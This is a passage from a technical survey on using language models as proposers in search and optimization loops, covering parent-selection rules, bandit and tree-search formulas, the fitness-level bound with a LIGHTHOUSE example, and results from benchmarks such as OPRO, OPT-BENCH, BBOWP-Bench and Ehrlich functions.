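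Li argues that annealing helps only if the proposer can reach several separate peaks. Random changes can reach almost anything, but a language model's proposals cluster in a narrow, conventional region. If that region has one peak, greedy search climbs it directly. In Li's tests with Claude Opus 4.6, greedy search did as well as annealing or better.

### Keeping several candidates

Top-k selection keeps the k best candidates and picks the parent from them at random. A rule called epsilon-greedy adds a small probability ε of picking from the whole history instead, including candidates that scored badly. Gupta and colleagues combine the two:

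$$\text{parent} \sim \begin{cases} \text{the } k \text{ best in } H & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \text{all of } H & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With k = 1 and ε = 0 this is greedy search again.

Beam search expands every candidate it has kept, pools the results and keeps the b best. In ProTeGi, Pryzant and colleagues used a beam of four prompts and tested up to eight successors of each, so they chose the next four from at most 32 candidates. The pool contained only the new prompts, so a parent was dropped even if it was better than all its successors, and the best score could fall from one round to the next.

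Fitness-weighted sampling gives every candidate some chance and better ones a higher chance. FunSearch, as *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes it, uses the Boltzmann formula:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, offer a version that depends only on rank. The best candidate has rank r = 1, the next has rank 2, and so on:

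$$P_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 all candidates are equally likely to be selected, and as α grows the rule approaches greedy search. Because the rule uses ranks, the user doesn't have to find a temperature to suit the scale of the scores.

Suppose the email search holds four instructions that scored 79, 74, 72 and 61 percent. The table gives each one's chance, in percent, of becoming the next parent.

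| Score | Greedy | Top-2 | Epsilon-greedy (k = 1, ε = 0.2) | Boltzmann (T = 0.05) | Rank (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 100 | 50 | 85 | 61 | 48 |
| 74 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 22 | 24 |
| 72 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 61 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

A high scorer can keep winning such draws long after changes to it stop producing improvements, so several systems also consider how many children each candidate has. ShinkaEvolve can multiply a candidate's weight by 1/(1 + c), where c is its number of children, so four children cut the weight to a fifth. *SePO* (2026), a prompt optimizer, uses a milder penalty that roughly halves the weight after four children. It also admits a child that scores below its parent if the gap is within the noise of the evaluation.

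Other safeguards are meant to keep the candidates varied. ShinkaEvolve compares each new program with the old ones before evaluating it. If its similarity to the closest match exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. FunSearch splits its programs into groups, called islands, that evolve independently. Every four hours it erases the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

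### Bandit rules

None of these formulas takes into account how reliable a score is. An instruction that sorted 15 of 20 emails correctly may be better than one that sorted 79 of 100, because 20 emails are a small sample. Bandit rules, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, add a bonus for uncertainty. The best-known is the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{s}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

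Here s̄ is the candidate's average score, n_i is the number of trials it has had, n is the number of trials overall, and c is a constant. At each step, the search picks the candidate with the highest total. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) uses this rule to decide which game-playing program a language model should change next. Pryzant and colleagues use a similar rule to decide which prompt to test on more examples.

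Suppose one instruction has averaged 79 percent over 80 emails and another 74 percent over 20. With c = 0.1, their totals are 0.824 and 0.808, so the first instruction gets the next email. With c = 0.2, the totals are 0.858 and 0.876, so the second gets it.

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For independent scores between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that an average over n_i trials misses the true value by ε or more:

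$$\Pr\left(|\bar{s}_i - \mu_i| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-2\,n_i\,\varepsilon^2\right)$$

If ε equals the whole bonus at c = 1, the right-hand side shrinks to 2/n⁴, so the true value almost never lies above the total. But the margin is then very wide. For the instruction with 80 emails, the bonus would be 0.34, which is much larger than a difference of a few points. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) applies the inequality to scores from a language model acting as judge. This requires assuming that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when one judge grades many similar texts.

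Pryzant and colleagues point out that UCB is designed to collect a high total reward over all trials, while a prompt search only needs to identify the best candidate at the end. Successive halving suits that goal better. For example, suppose eight prompts share a budget of 240 emails, split evenly over three rounds. In the first round, each prompt is tested on 10 emails, and the worse four are dropped. The remaining four get 20 emails each, and the best two of those get 40 each. Splitting the emails evenly among all eight prompts would have given each one 30, including the weak ones.

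### Tree search

Every new candidate comes from a parent, so the history of a search forms a family tree. Tree search judges a parent by its descendants as well as by its own score. In the version that Gupta and colleagues describe, the value of x is the best score found anywhere below it:

$$Q(x) = \max_{d \,\in\, \{x\} \,\cup\, \text{descendants}(x)} s(d)$$

In the email run, "Say whether this email is about billing, delivery or something else" scored 72, but one of its descendants scored 83, so the prompt's value is the maximum, 83. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), which searches for faster programs for graphics chips, also uses the maximum. Textbook tree search, developed for games, averages the results instead. Using the maximum makes sense when the goal is one excellent candidate and a failed candidate wastes only its own evaluation.

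A rule called UCT adds a bonus for candidates that the search has seldom expanded, where n_x counts the expansions of x and n_parent those of its parent:

$$\text{UCT}(x) = Q(x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_{\text{parent}}+1)}{1+n_x}}$$

The best candidate and all its ancestors have the same Q, so the search chooses among them by the bonus alone. As a result, it regularly returns to earlier versions and tries another direction from there.

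PUCT, a variant from the game-playing program AlphaZero, also weights the bonus by a guess at how promising x is:

$$\text{PUCT}(x) = Q(x) + c\,P(x)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+t}}{1+n_x}$$

Here t is the number of steps so far. In Gupta and colleagues' version, P depends on rank. With ten candidates, the best gets 10/55, the next 9/55, and the worst 1/55. A Google system for scientific software, in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), replaces the scores themselves with ranks, which makes it easier to use one value of c for all tasks. The system's task scores level off after 300 to 1,000 candidates.

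### Bayesian optimization with a surrogate model

All the rules so far need a score before they can judge a candidate. When an evaluation means a week in a laboratory, it helps to predict the score first. Bayesian optimization does this with its statistical model of the objective, called a surrogate. A common rule combines the surrogate's prediction μ with its uncertainty σ and evaluates the candidate with the highest

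$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The constant κ has the same role as c in UCB. Suppose the proposer has written two instructions, one that closely resembles the current best and one unlike anything tried before. The surrogate predicts 0.80 ± 0.01 for the first and 0.77 ± 0.04 for the second. At κ = 2 the totals are 0.82 and 0.85, so the second instruction goes to the evaluator, whereas at κ = 0 the first would.

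*Monte Carlo Elites* (2021) mentions an earlier system, SAIL, that used this method to choose which designs to simulate. The method is harder to apply to text, because the surrogate needs a measure of how similar two candidates are, and similar prompts don't always score alike, as with the GSM8K phrases. A language model can also serve as the surrogate, as in *GPU Forecasters*, where language models predict how long a program will take to run.

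### When is greedy search enough?

With so many rules available, it is useful to know when the simplest one will do. Evolutionary computation has a theorem on this, the fitness-level bound. Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, credit it to Ingo Wegener. Sort all candidates into levels 1 to m by score, with the best at level m. Suppose that from any candidate at level i, a proposal reaches a higher level with probability at least p_i. Then the expected number of proposals that greedy search needs to reach the top is

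$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proposals}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

To prove the bound, let W be the expected number of tries until an event with probability p occurs. The first try always happens, and with probability 1 − p the wait starts over, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. Greedy search never falls back to a lower level, so it waits at each level at most once. The sum of the expected waits is an upper bound because a proposal can skip levels.

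Take a hidden string of ten letters, LIGHTHOUSE, and an evaluator that counts how many letters of a guess are right and in the right place. There are 26^10 possible strings, about 141 trillion. The search starts with no letter right. Each proposal picks one of the ten positions at random and puts a random letter there. With i letters already right, the proposal has to hit one of the 10 − i wrong positions and draw the one right letter out of 26:

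$$p_i = \frac{10-i}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{26}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{9}\frac{1}{p_i} = 260\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{10}\right) \approx 760$$

So about 760 proposals are enough to search 141 trillion strings. The bound is exact here because a one-letter change can't skip a level. *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing, 2016) derives the same kind of formula for changes that always pick a different letter, which lowers the number to about 732. The first letter takes 26 proposals on average and the last takes 260, because by then nine changes in ten fall on a letter that is already right.

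If we replace the random changes with a proposer that improves the guess 30 percent of the time at every level, each letter takes an average of 3.3 proposals and the whole string about 33. The selection rule is the same.

The bound also shows which levels need the most proposals. If a proposal has a 30 percent chance of leaving the current level at nine levels and a 0.1 percent chance at the tenth, the total is about 1,030 proposals, and 1,000 of them are needed for the tenth. Greedy search is enough when no level is nearly impossible to leave, though it may not be the fastest rule. The bound assumes a noiseless evaluator, but scores from a sample of 100 emails are noisy.

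How much each proposal changes also affects the probabilities. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that rewrites all k blocks of a solution at once and gets each one right half the time. It needs about 2^k tries, or roughly 1,000 for ten blocks. If the model instead rewrote one random block per proposal and the evaluator counted correct blocks, greedy search would need about 59 tries, by the same sum as for the letters.

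### Three ways for a search to fail

The string example can fail in three different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

**The proposer produces no improvement.** Suppose the proposer never writes the letter G. Then p_i is zero once the other nine letters are right, and the search never finishes. A better selection rule can't help, because no candidate improves on the current one. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar when language models wrote programs to pack 26 circles into a square. Runs with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, tended to stall near a score of 0.73 because the model kept adjusting the layout by hand. The larger GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.98 by writing programs that searched over the circles' centers and calculated the best radii. The remedy is a stronger proposer or a more informative prompt.

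**Greedy search can reject guesses that are closer to the answer.** Suppose the last two letters count only as a pair, so that a guess with eight letters right scores 8, a guess with nine right scores 7, and the full string scores 10. Researchers call such a dip in score a valley. Greedy search rejects the guess with nine right however often the proposer writes it, so it never finishes if proposals change one letter at a time. If every proposal redraws two random positions, the right pair comes up on average once in 30,420 tries. The last two letters took 390 tries when each counted separately and proposals changed one letter at a time. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), in which language models design evolutionary algorithms and prove how long they take, gives the general rule for strings of n bits. Crossing a valley k bits wide typically takes on the order of n^k steps, because k bits have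 to change at once. For 100 bits and a width of three, that is about a million steps. Annealing could accept the guess that scores 7 and continue from it, and top-k selection could keep it alongside the guess that scores 8.

In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), the parents' scores only weakly predicted which parent would lead to the best descendant. Language model agents designed variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and kept three parents per round. In one round the parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The lowest-scoring parent led to a descendant that scored 52.5, while the top scorer's best descendant reached 48.4. Over 21 rounds, the top scorer had the strongest descendant ten times, compared with about seven expected from picking a parent at random.

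**The evaluator gives no signal.** If the evaluator scores only an exact match, with 1 for LIGHTHOUSE and 0 for everything else, "LIGHTHOUSA" scores the same as "QQQQQQQQQQ". The ten levels become one, with a tiny chance of leaving it. No selection rule can help, because all wrong guesses have the same score. Each failed guess rules out only itself, so trying strings without repetition takes about 70 trillion guesses on average, or more than 2,000 years at 1,000 guesses a second. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, call this kind of function a needle in a haystack and note that sampling gives an algorithm no information about where the needle is.

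When the evaluator answers only yes or no, the search has only the proposer's prior to guide it, so such an evaluator is much less of an obstacle when the proposer is likely to be right. If the target is a ten-letter English word and there are 20,000 of them, a proposer that guesses only those words will need about 10,000 guesses on average. The 2023 FunSearch paper states that the method works best with a score that measures degrees of improvement, and that proving theorems was out of scope because there was no clear way to grade an unfinished proof. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted.

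A short test can often show whether the evaluator, the selection rule, or the proposer is at fault. If nearly all scores in the log are identical, the evaluator is the problem. Otherwise, the next step is to draw 100 new proposals from the best candidate. If none is an improvement, the chance that any one proposal improves on that candidate is probably below 3 percent. The same test can then be run on a few lower-scoring candidates. If their descendants overtake the best candidate, the selection rule was discarding useful candidates. If they don't, the proposer is more likely at fault.

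## Which benchmarks test this, and what makes a task hard?

When a search ends with a weak candidate, the cause may be the proposer, the selection rule or the evaluator. On a real problem, it can also be unclear whether the candidate is weak, because nobody knows the best possible answer. Benchmarks reduce this uncertainty by fixing the task, the evaluator and the budget, so that researchers can compare the result with a known optimum, a classical algorithm's result or an expert's solution.

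### The families of test

| Family | Candidate | Evaluator | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | an instruction | a fixed model that answers sample questions | share of test questions right |
| Routes and other NP-hard problems | an order of cities, a choice of items | a script that checks the rules and adds up the length or value | distance from the best known answer |
| Numerical functions | a list of numbers | a formula that the model cannot see | distance from the optimum |
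| Symbolic equations | a formula | a script that compares its predictions with data | prediction error |
| Word and molecule search | a string of characters | a matching rule, or a program that estimates a chemical property | best score, or average of the ten best |
| Heuristic code | a program for a whole class of problems | a run on test problems | average score against the best known |
| Machine-learning pipelines | a training script | a run on held-out data | accuracy or error, against experts |

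Any set of questions with known answers can serve as a prompt optimization benchmark. Yang and colleagues scored candidate prompts on small samples of about 260 GSM8K training questions and at most 50 questions from each BIG-Bench Hard task. They kept the remaining BIG-Bench Hard questions for the final test.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast exact method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of other problems. Nobody has found a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem. The best-known example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. These problems make convenient tests because a short script can check an answer, for example by confirming that a route visits every city once and adding up its length.

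In symbolic equation tests, the model receives measurements and has to find the formula behind them. For example, pendulums of length L = 1, 4 and 9 meters take about T = 2, 4 and 6 seconds to swing back and forth. The formula T = 2L gives 2, 8 and 18 seconds, an average squared error of about 53, while T = 2√L fits all three measurements. Redko and colleagues count this kind of discovery among the tasks that share the propose-and-evaluate loop.

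Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters (ethanol is CCO), so a language model can propose molecules as text. The evaluator might calculate how closely each molecule resembles a known drug.

In heuristic-code tasks, unlike the route family, each candidate is a reusable program, and ordinary code does the counting and checking. For one such benchmark, CO-Bench, *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) gives an average score of 0.797 for a tuned classical solver. Among programs that models wrote in one attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scored highest at 0.651, while FunSearch reached 0.842. Even the best searches produced valid solutions less often than the classical solver. ALE-Bench sets similar programming tasks, and MLE-bench covers machine-learning competitions.

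### How the results are measured

When the optimum is known, the natural measure is the optimality gap. For a route of length L and a shortest possible length L*, it is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{L - L^{*}}{L^{*}}$$

If the shortest route is 400 km, a 440 km route has a gap of 10 percent. For numerical functions, researchers usually report simple regret, the absolute difference between the optimum and the best score found.

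Many tasks have no known optimum, so some studies measure improvement over the starting solution. *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) divides the reduction in error by the starting solution's error. A search that reduces the error from 8 to 2 scores 0.75, while one that reduces it from 20 to 2 scores 0.9, so a worse starting point raises the score even when the final error is the same.

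Another option is to put the result on a scale from the starting solution to an expert's. If M is the task's own measure, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{M_{\text{found}} - M_{\text{start}}}{M_{\text{expert}} - M_{\text{start}}}$$

If a search starts at 78 percent accuracy and an expert scores 82 percent, reaching 80 percent closes half the gap. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

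Language models also produce answers that break the rules, such as a route that skips a city. Classical solvers rarely do this, so the share of invalid outputs should be reported in its own column of the results. Retrying after an invalid answer hides the failure but uses up some of the budget.

None of these numbers reflects how fast a search reached its result. Suppose two searches each have a budget of 200 evaluations. One jumps from a score of 0 to its final score of 0.8 after 20 evaluations, and the other makes the same jump after 180. The best score so far, averaged over the whole budget, is 0.72 for the fast search and 0.08 for the slow one. Researchers call this average the area under the curve (AUC). It matters most when each evaluation is an expensive experiment.

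### Routes and numbers

The first controlled tests of language models on classical optimization problems date from 2023 and 2024, and the models tested are now obsolete. For OPRO, Yang and colleagues placed cities at random on a map, drawing five maps for each number of cities. The search started from five random routes. At each step, the model received past routes with their lengths and wrote up to eight new ones. An exact solver supplied the shortest route. The researchers also ran two simple methods for comparison. Nearest neighbor always travels to the closest unvisited city, while farthest insertion grows a loop by adding the city whose shortest possible detour is longest. The table gives the average percentage by which each method's routes exceeded the shortest route.

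| Cities | Possible routes | Nearest neighbor | Farthest insertion | text-bison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 4 × 10^10 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 30.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 3 × 10^62 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 219.8 | 133.0 | 11.0 |

GPT-4 found the shortest route on all five maps with ten cities, after about ten steps, or at most 80 proposals. It did so on four maps with 15 cities, two with 20 and none with 50. With 50 cities, text-bison's routes were about three times as long as necessary. GPT-4's were still close in length to those from farthest insertion, but that method needs only a few lines of code and no trial and error.

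In 2024, Huang, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with five models in *Exploring the True Potential* and counted invalid answers. They ended a run if the model failed 100 times to write a valid route. GPT-4's gap grew from 0 percent with 10 cities to 0.9 percent with 20 and 11 percent with 30. GPT-3.5 needed 0.2 retries per run with 10 cities and 24 with 25 cities, and it failed entirely with 30. Gemini Pro failed with 25 cities. InternLM, a 20-billion-parameter open model, added so much extra text to its answers that it never completed a run.

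One experiment tested whether the models used the map to find short routes. When the prompt contained random coordinates instead of the true ones, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro found longer routes. Moving the whole map sideways did little harm. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with true or random coordinates, so it was probably learning only from the lengths of past routes.

Early results on numerical functions are less impressive than they look, because many textbook functions have their minimum at (0, 0), a point GPT-4 tended to propose. It found the minimum of a simple bowl-shaped function exactly, but often missed after the researchers moved the minimum slightly. Including more decimal places in the prompt didn't reliably help, and sometimes made results worse.

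Models have since improved a great deal. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, gave Claude Opus 5 five standard functions with a budget of 120 evaluations each. They tested each function in its original form and in a disguised version, with the axes shuffled, flipped and stretched and the scores rescaled. Opus 5 beat a standard Bayesian optimizer on most of the ten versions. It found the exact minimum of the original Ackley and Rastrigin functions, which both have many small dips around one deep one, but not of the disguised versions. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized the function from the scores and then recalled where the minimum lies. It solved two simpler functions even in disguise. A high score on a well-known function may therefore reflect memory as much as search ability.

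Hu and colleagues then tested models on 23 molecule-design tasks, allowing only 210 evaluations instead of the benchmark's usual 10,000. The ten best molecules that Opus 5 found averaged 0.596, compared with 0.590 for GenMol, a model trained specifically on molecules, and 0.738 for ExLLM, which places a language model inside a purpose-built search program. GenMol still had a higher AUC than Opus 5 on 13 of the 23 tasks.

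Language models are still poorly suited to proposing routes directly. In their 2026 survey, Peran and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 variables. Training can raise that limit. They describe a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on seven kinds of NP-hard problem, that comes within 1 to 8 percent of the optimum without running any code.

### OPT-BENCH: does the history help?

A model can improve over a run simply because it gets more attempts. To test whether past results help, one has to run the same model for the same number of steps without showing it those results. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19 models.

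The machine-learning half of the benchmark consists of 20 competitions from the website Kaggle, such as forecasting demand for rental bikes, predicting house prices and estimating the age of crabs. Each candidate is a Python training script. The language model starts from a working but mediocre script that an AI agent prepared and four experts polished, and it may change the learning method, its settings and the input features. The expert standard is a gold-medal solution from the competition.

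The other half has ten combinatorial problems:

- graph coloring, Hamiltonian cycle, maximum clique and minimum cut
- knapsack, subset sum, set cover and maximum set
- meeting scheduling and the traveling salesman problem

The benchmark lists all ten problems as NP-hard, although minimum cut in its usual form has a fast exact solution. Here the model must write the answer itself, such as a list of cities, and cannot run code. A script checks the answer and returns the score or an error message such as "Node visited twice". The expert standard comes from an ordinary heuristic, such as a greedy rule or simulated annealing, so it isn't necessarily optimal.

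At each step the model tries to improve its last valid candidate or, after an error, to repair the faulty one. The table shows the results after 20 steps. A "win" is a task on which the run with history beat the run without it. The gap is the difference between the starting solution and the expert's. All numbers except the wins are percentages.

| Model | ML wins (of 20) | ML gap closed, with history | NP wins (of 10) | NP gap closed, with / without | NP invalid answers, with / without |
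|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 61 | 4 | 47 / 54 | 22 / 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 58 | 4 | 53 / 55 | 4 / 2 |
| o3-mini | 13 | 65 | 5 | 73 / 69 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 53 | 7 | 45 / 40 | 6 / 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 48 | 7 | 52 / 47 | 18 / 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 53 | 7 | 66 / 58 | 6 / 12 |
| Grok 3 | 15 | 63 | 6 | 62 / 58 | 12 / 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 11 | 60 | 5 | 79 / 76 | 0 / 0 |
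| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 62 | 5 | 76 / 76 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 13 | 60 | 6 | 57 / 55 | 6 / 10 |
| InternLM3-8B | 10 | 30 | 6 | 24 / 20 | 18 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 | 15 | 8 | 21 / 14 | 38 / 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 20 | 6 | 35 / 33 | 24 / 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12 | 30 | 6 | 47 / 43 | 18 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11 | 45 | 6 | 52 / 46 | 20 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 45 | 4 | 47 / 44 | 22 / 32 |
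| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 38 | 5 | 63 / 60 | 12 / 20 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 54 | 6 | 69 / 68 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 58 | 5 | 60 / 60 | 6 / 10 |

Li and colleagues conclude that feedback drives improvement on the machine-learning tasks and does much less on the NP problems. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which won 18 of 20 machine-learning tasks with history but did better without it on the NP problems. The contrast is weaker across the whole table, where runs with history won 62 percent of the machine-learning comparisons and 57 percent of the NP ones. Among the first ten models listed, the figures are 69 and 56 percent. A fair coin lands heads 14 or more times in 20 tosses about 6 percent of the time, so most single results in the first column mean little by themselves.

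On the NP problems, history increased the share of the gap closed for 15 of the 19 models, but only by about three points on average. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained mainly because it wrote fewer invalid answers. On the machine-learning tasks, history made it perform worse, perhaps because it could not interpret long error reports. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, wrote no invalid NP answers at 20 steps and did nearly as well without history as with it.

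The paper also reports an "improvement rate", the average ratio of the score with history to the score without it, which reaches 2.15 for GPT-4.1. This average is hard to interpret. Twelve of the 20 competitions are scored by error, so their ratios must be inverted, and one task with a tiny error can dominate the average.

#### Discarding instead of repairing

One possible reason a record of past attempts helps so little with routes is that models often start over instead of repairing a failed route. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point of a network once, using only the existing links. Suppose there are four towns, with roads A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and C–D. The trip A, B, C, D, A fails because no road joins D to A, but swapping C and D gives A, B, D, C, A, which uses only existing roads. According to Li and colleagues, a person would make such a local repair, while the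 models often wrote a whole new route. They support this with a few example runs and don't count how often it happens. When a model starts over, it makes almost no use of the error message, and its next attempt is close to an independent draw.

A training script is easier to improve through small edits than a route is. Changing one setting usually leaves a working script with a slightly different score, so the next change can build on it. A single edit to a route usually breaks a rule, so it has to be paired with another that fixes the violation.

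#### Distance from the experts

On the machine-learning tasks, the best model, o3-mini, closed 65 percent of the gap to the gold-medal solutions. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking closed 79 percent of the gap on the NP problems, where the standard is lower. In a separate test on the machine-learning tasks, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 reduced the share of the gap that GPT-4o closed from 58 to 40 percent but made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B.

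The tests left out Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 because of cost, so they describe models from 2024 and 2025. More recent models do well on at least one related task. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), models try to improve a harness, the program that decides how a fixed language model uses its tools. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.8, both far above the starting harness. The harness was easier to improve on web search than on other kinds of task because it initially lacked navigation steps that the models could add.

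### BBOWP-Bench: hiding the problem statement

The tests so far fix the form of a candidate in advance, but for a new problem, choosing that form is part of the work. *BBOWP-Bench* (Yamada, Hiroshima and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice separately. The model reads a description in ordinary language, chooses the variables and their ranges, and picks one of ten standard optimizers, which then proposes all the candidates. The 23 tasks come from machine-learning settings (7), chemistry and materials (9), car-crash structures (2) and robot control (5).

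Each task has an Easy description that lists all variables with their allowed ranges, an Intermediate one that gives partial clues, and a Hard one that gives only the background and the goal. To compare tasks with different units, the researchers drew 2,000 random combinations of ranges and optimizer for each task. A model's score is the share of these combinations that its own choice matches or beats, averaged over 22 tasks with 100 evaluations each.

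| Description | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.940 | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Intermediate | 0.420 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.439 |
| Hard | 0.491 | 0.443 | 0.426 | 0.446 |

Human experts who had read the Easy descriptions scored 0.927, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash. Without the list of variables, all four models' scores fell by about half, and giving them partial clues worked no better than giving them none.

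The drop depended on the field. For the settings of a common machine-learning method, all four models named the important variables and sensible ranges even from the Hard description, because textbooks list them. One of the crash tasks has five variables, including a wall thickness between 0.7 and 3.0. From the Hard description, three models guessed ranges that overlapped this one, such as 1.0 to 5.0. GPT-5 mini chose 0.0005 to 0.02, which looks like a thickness in meters, and got the worst possible score.

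Part of this is an artifact of the benchmark. Designing the structure in meters isn't a mistake, but the fixed evaluator expects one particular unit. It also has to match the model's variable names to its own, which failed when Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the controls of a balancing robot w_0 to w_3. The random combinations already use the correct variables, so a Hard score below 0.5 doesn't mean the model did worse than somebody guessing from the same description. There are no human scores for the Hard version.

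The models chose optimizers well. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked a Bayesian method for 78 percent of the tasks when it was allowed 100 evaluations, and for 30 percent when it was allowed 10,000. This makes sense because Bayesian methods work well with few evaluations, while evolutionary methods make better use of many.

### What makes a task hard?

Routes, training scripts and molecules differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate what makes a task hard. *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) introduces artificial tasks whose sources of difficulty can be adjusted one at a time. The tasks are called Ehrlich functions, after the immunologist Paul Ehrlich, because they imitate the search for an antibody that binds to a target.

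A candidate is a string of L letters. Certain pairs of neighboring letters are forbidden, just as many protein sequences do not fold, and a string that contains one scores minus infinity. The string should contain c hidden patterns called motifs. A motif consists of k letters at fixed distances from each other, for instance an M, a T two places later and a K three places after that. It may start anywhere. If m_i is the largest number of letters of motif i that are in place together, an allowed string scores

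$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{c} \frac{1}{q}\left\lfloor \frac{q\,m_i}{k} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and q sets how fine the score is. With q = k, every letter counts. For example, if two four-letter motifs have three and two letters in place, the score is 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. A perfect string scores 1.

A larger search space doesn't always make a task harder. In Stanton and colleagues' tests with a genetic algorithm, lengthening the strings made the task harder only up to a point and then easier, probably because the motifs had more room. More motifs, or longer ones, always made it harder. Size creates extra difficulty for a language model, which must write every part of a candidate at once and fit past candidates into its prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this on the simple bowl-shaped function, where each number can be optimized separately. With 16 numbers, GPT-3.5, GPT-4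 and Gemini Pro all failed to reach the minimum within 100 rounds. From 16 to 64 numbers, GPT-3.5's result got more than ten times worse, and at 128 the history no longer fit in its prompt. Guo, Tsai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse as the count rose from 3 to 48 numbers.

A task is harder when most edits break its constraints. If each letter rules out a tenth of the letters that could follow it, a random string of 32 letters is valid about 4 percent of the time, and a random string of 128 letters about once in 650,000. A search therefore has to stay near strings already known to be valid, which makes it slow. When Stanton and colleagues tuned their genetic algorithm to make bigger changes, it searched deeper but spent most of its evaluations on invalid strings.

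Language models had the same trouble. In *Generalists vs. Specialists*, Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking the complete rules of a function with 32 letters and four motifs, including all the forbidden pairs. In eight attempts each, Gemini found a perfect string at least once, while o1 never scored above 0.0625. Most answers were forbidden or scored close to zero. The models could solve this task without any scores by carefully keeping track of the rules, so it tests constraint handling rather than search.

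Chen and colleagues then trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, on its own scored strings, with 2,000 evaluations per round. When it changed more than 30 percent of a string, fewer than 20 percent of the results were allowed. It beat LaMBO-2, a specialized protein-design method with about one ten-thousandth as many parameters, on one function of medium difficulty and lost to it on another. These tests date from early 2025, and current models may well do better. Specialized methods have improved too. The one in *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) beat LaMBO-2 in 19 of 20 runs and tied the other, on strings of 256 letters with four motifs of eight letters each.

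A task is harder when its parts interact. In the LIGHTHOUSE example, each right letter added one point regardless of the others. Ehrlich functions multiply the motifs' scores, so the value of a letter depends on the rest of the string. The last letter of one motif raises the score by 0.125 if the other motif is half complete, and by 0.25 if it is complete. The same letter may also overwrite part of another motif or create a forbidden pair. Routes have interacting parts too, since moving one city changes the links at both its old and its new place. In these tasks, a search can't improve each part separately and then combine the best versions.

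In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, the coarseness of the score mattered more than any other setting. With eight-letter motifs, the genetic algorithm did well when every correct letter raised the score, much worse when the score rose only with every second letter, and very poorly when it rose only with every fourth. The algorithm changed one or two letters at a time, but raising the score could require four exact letters, with no gain for partial progress. It failed to solve some of the harder functions even after 500 million evaluations.

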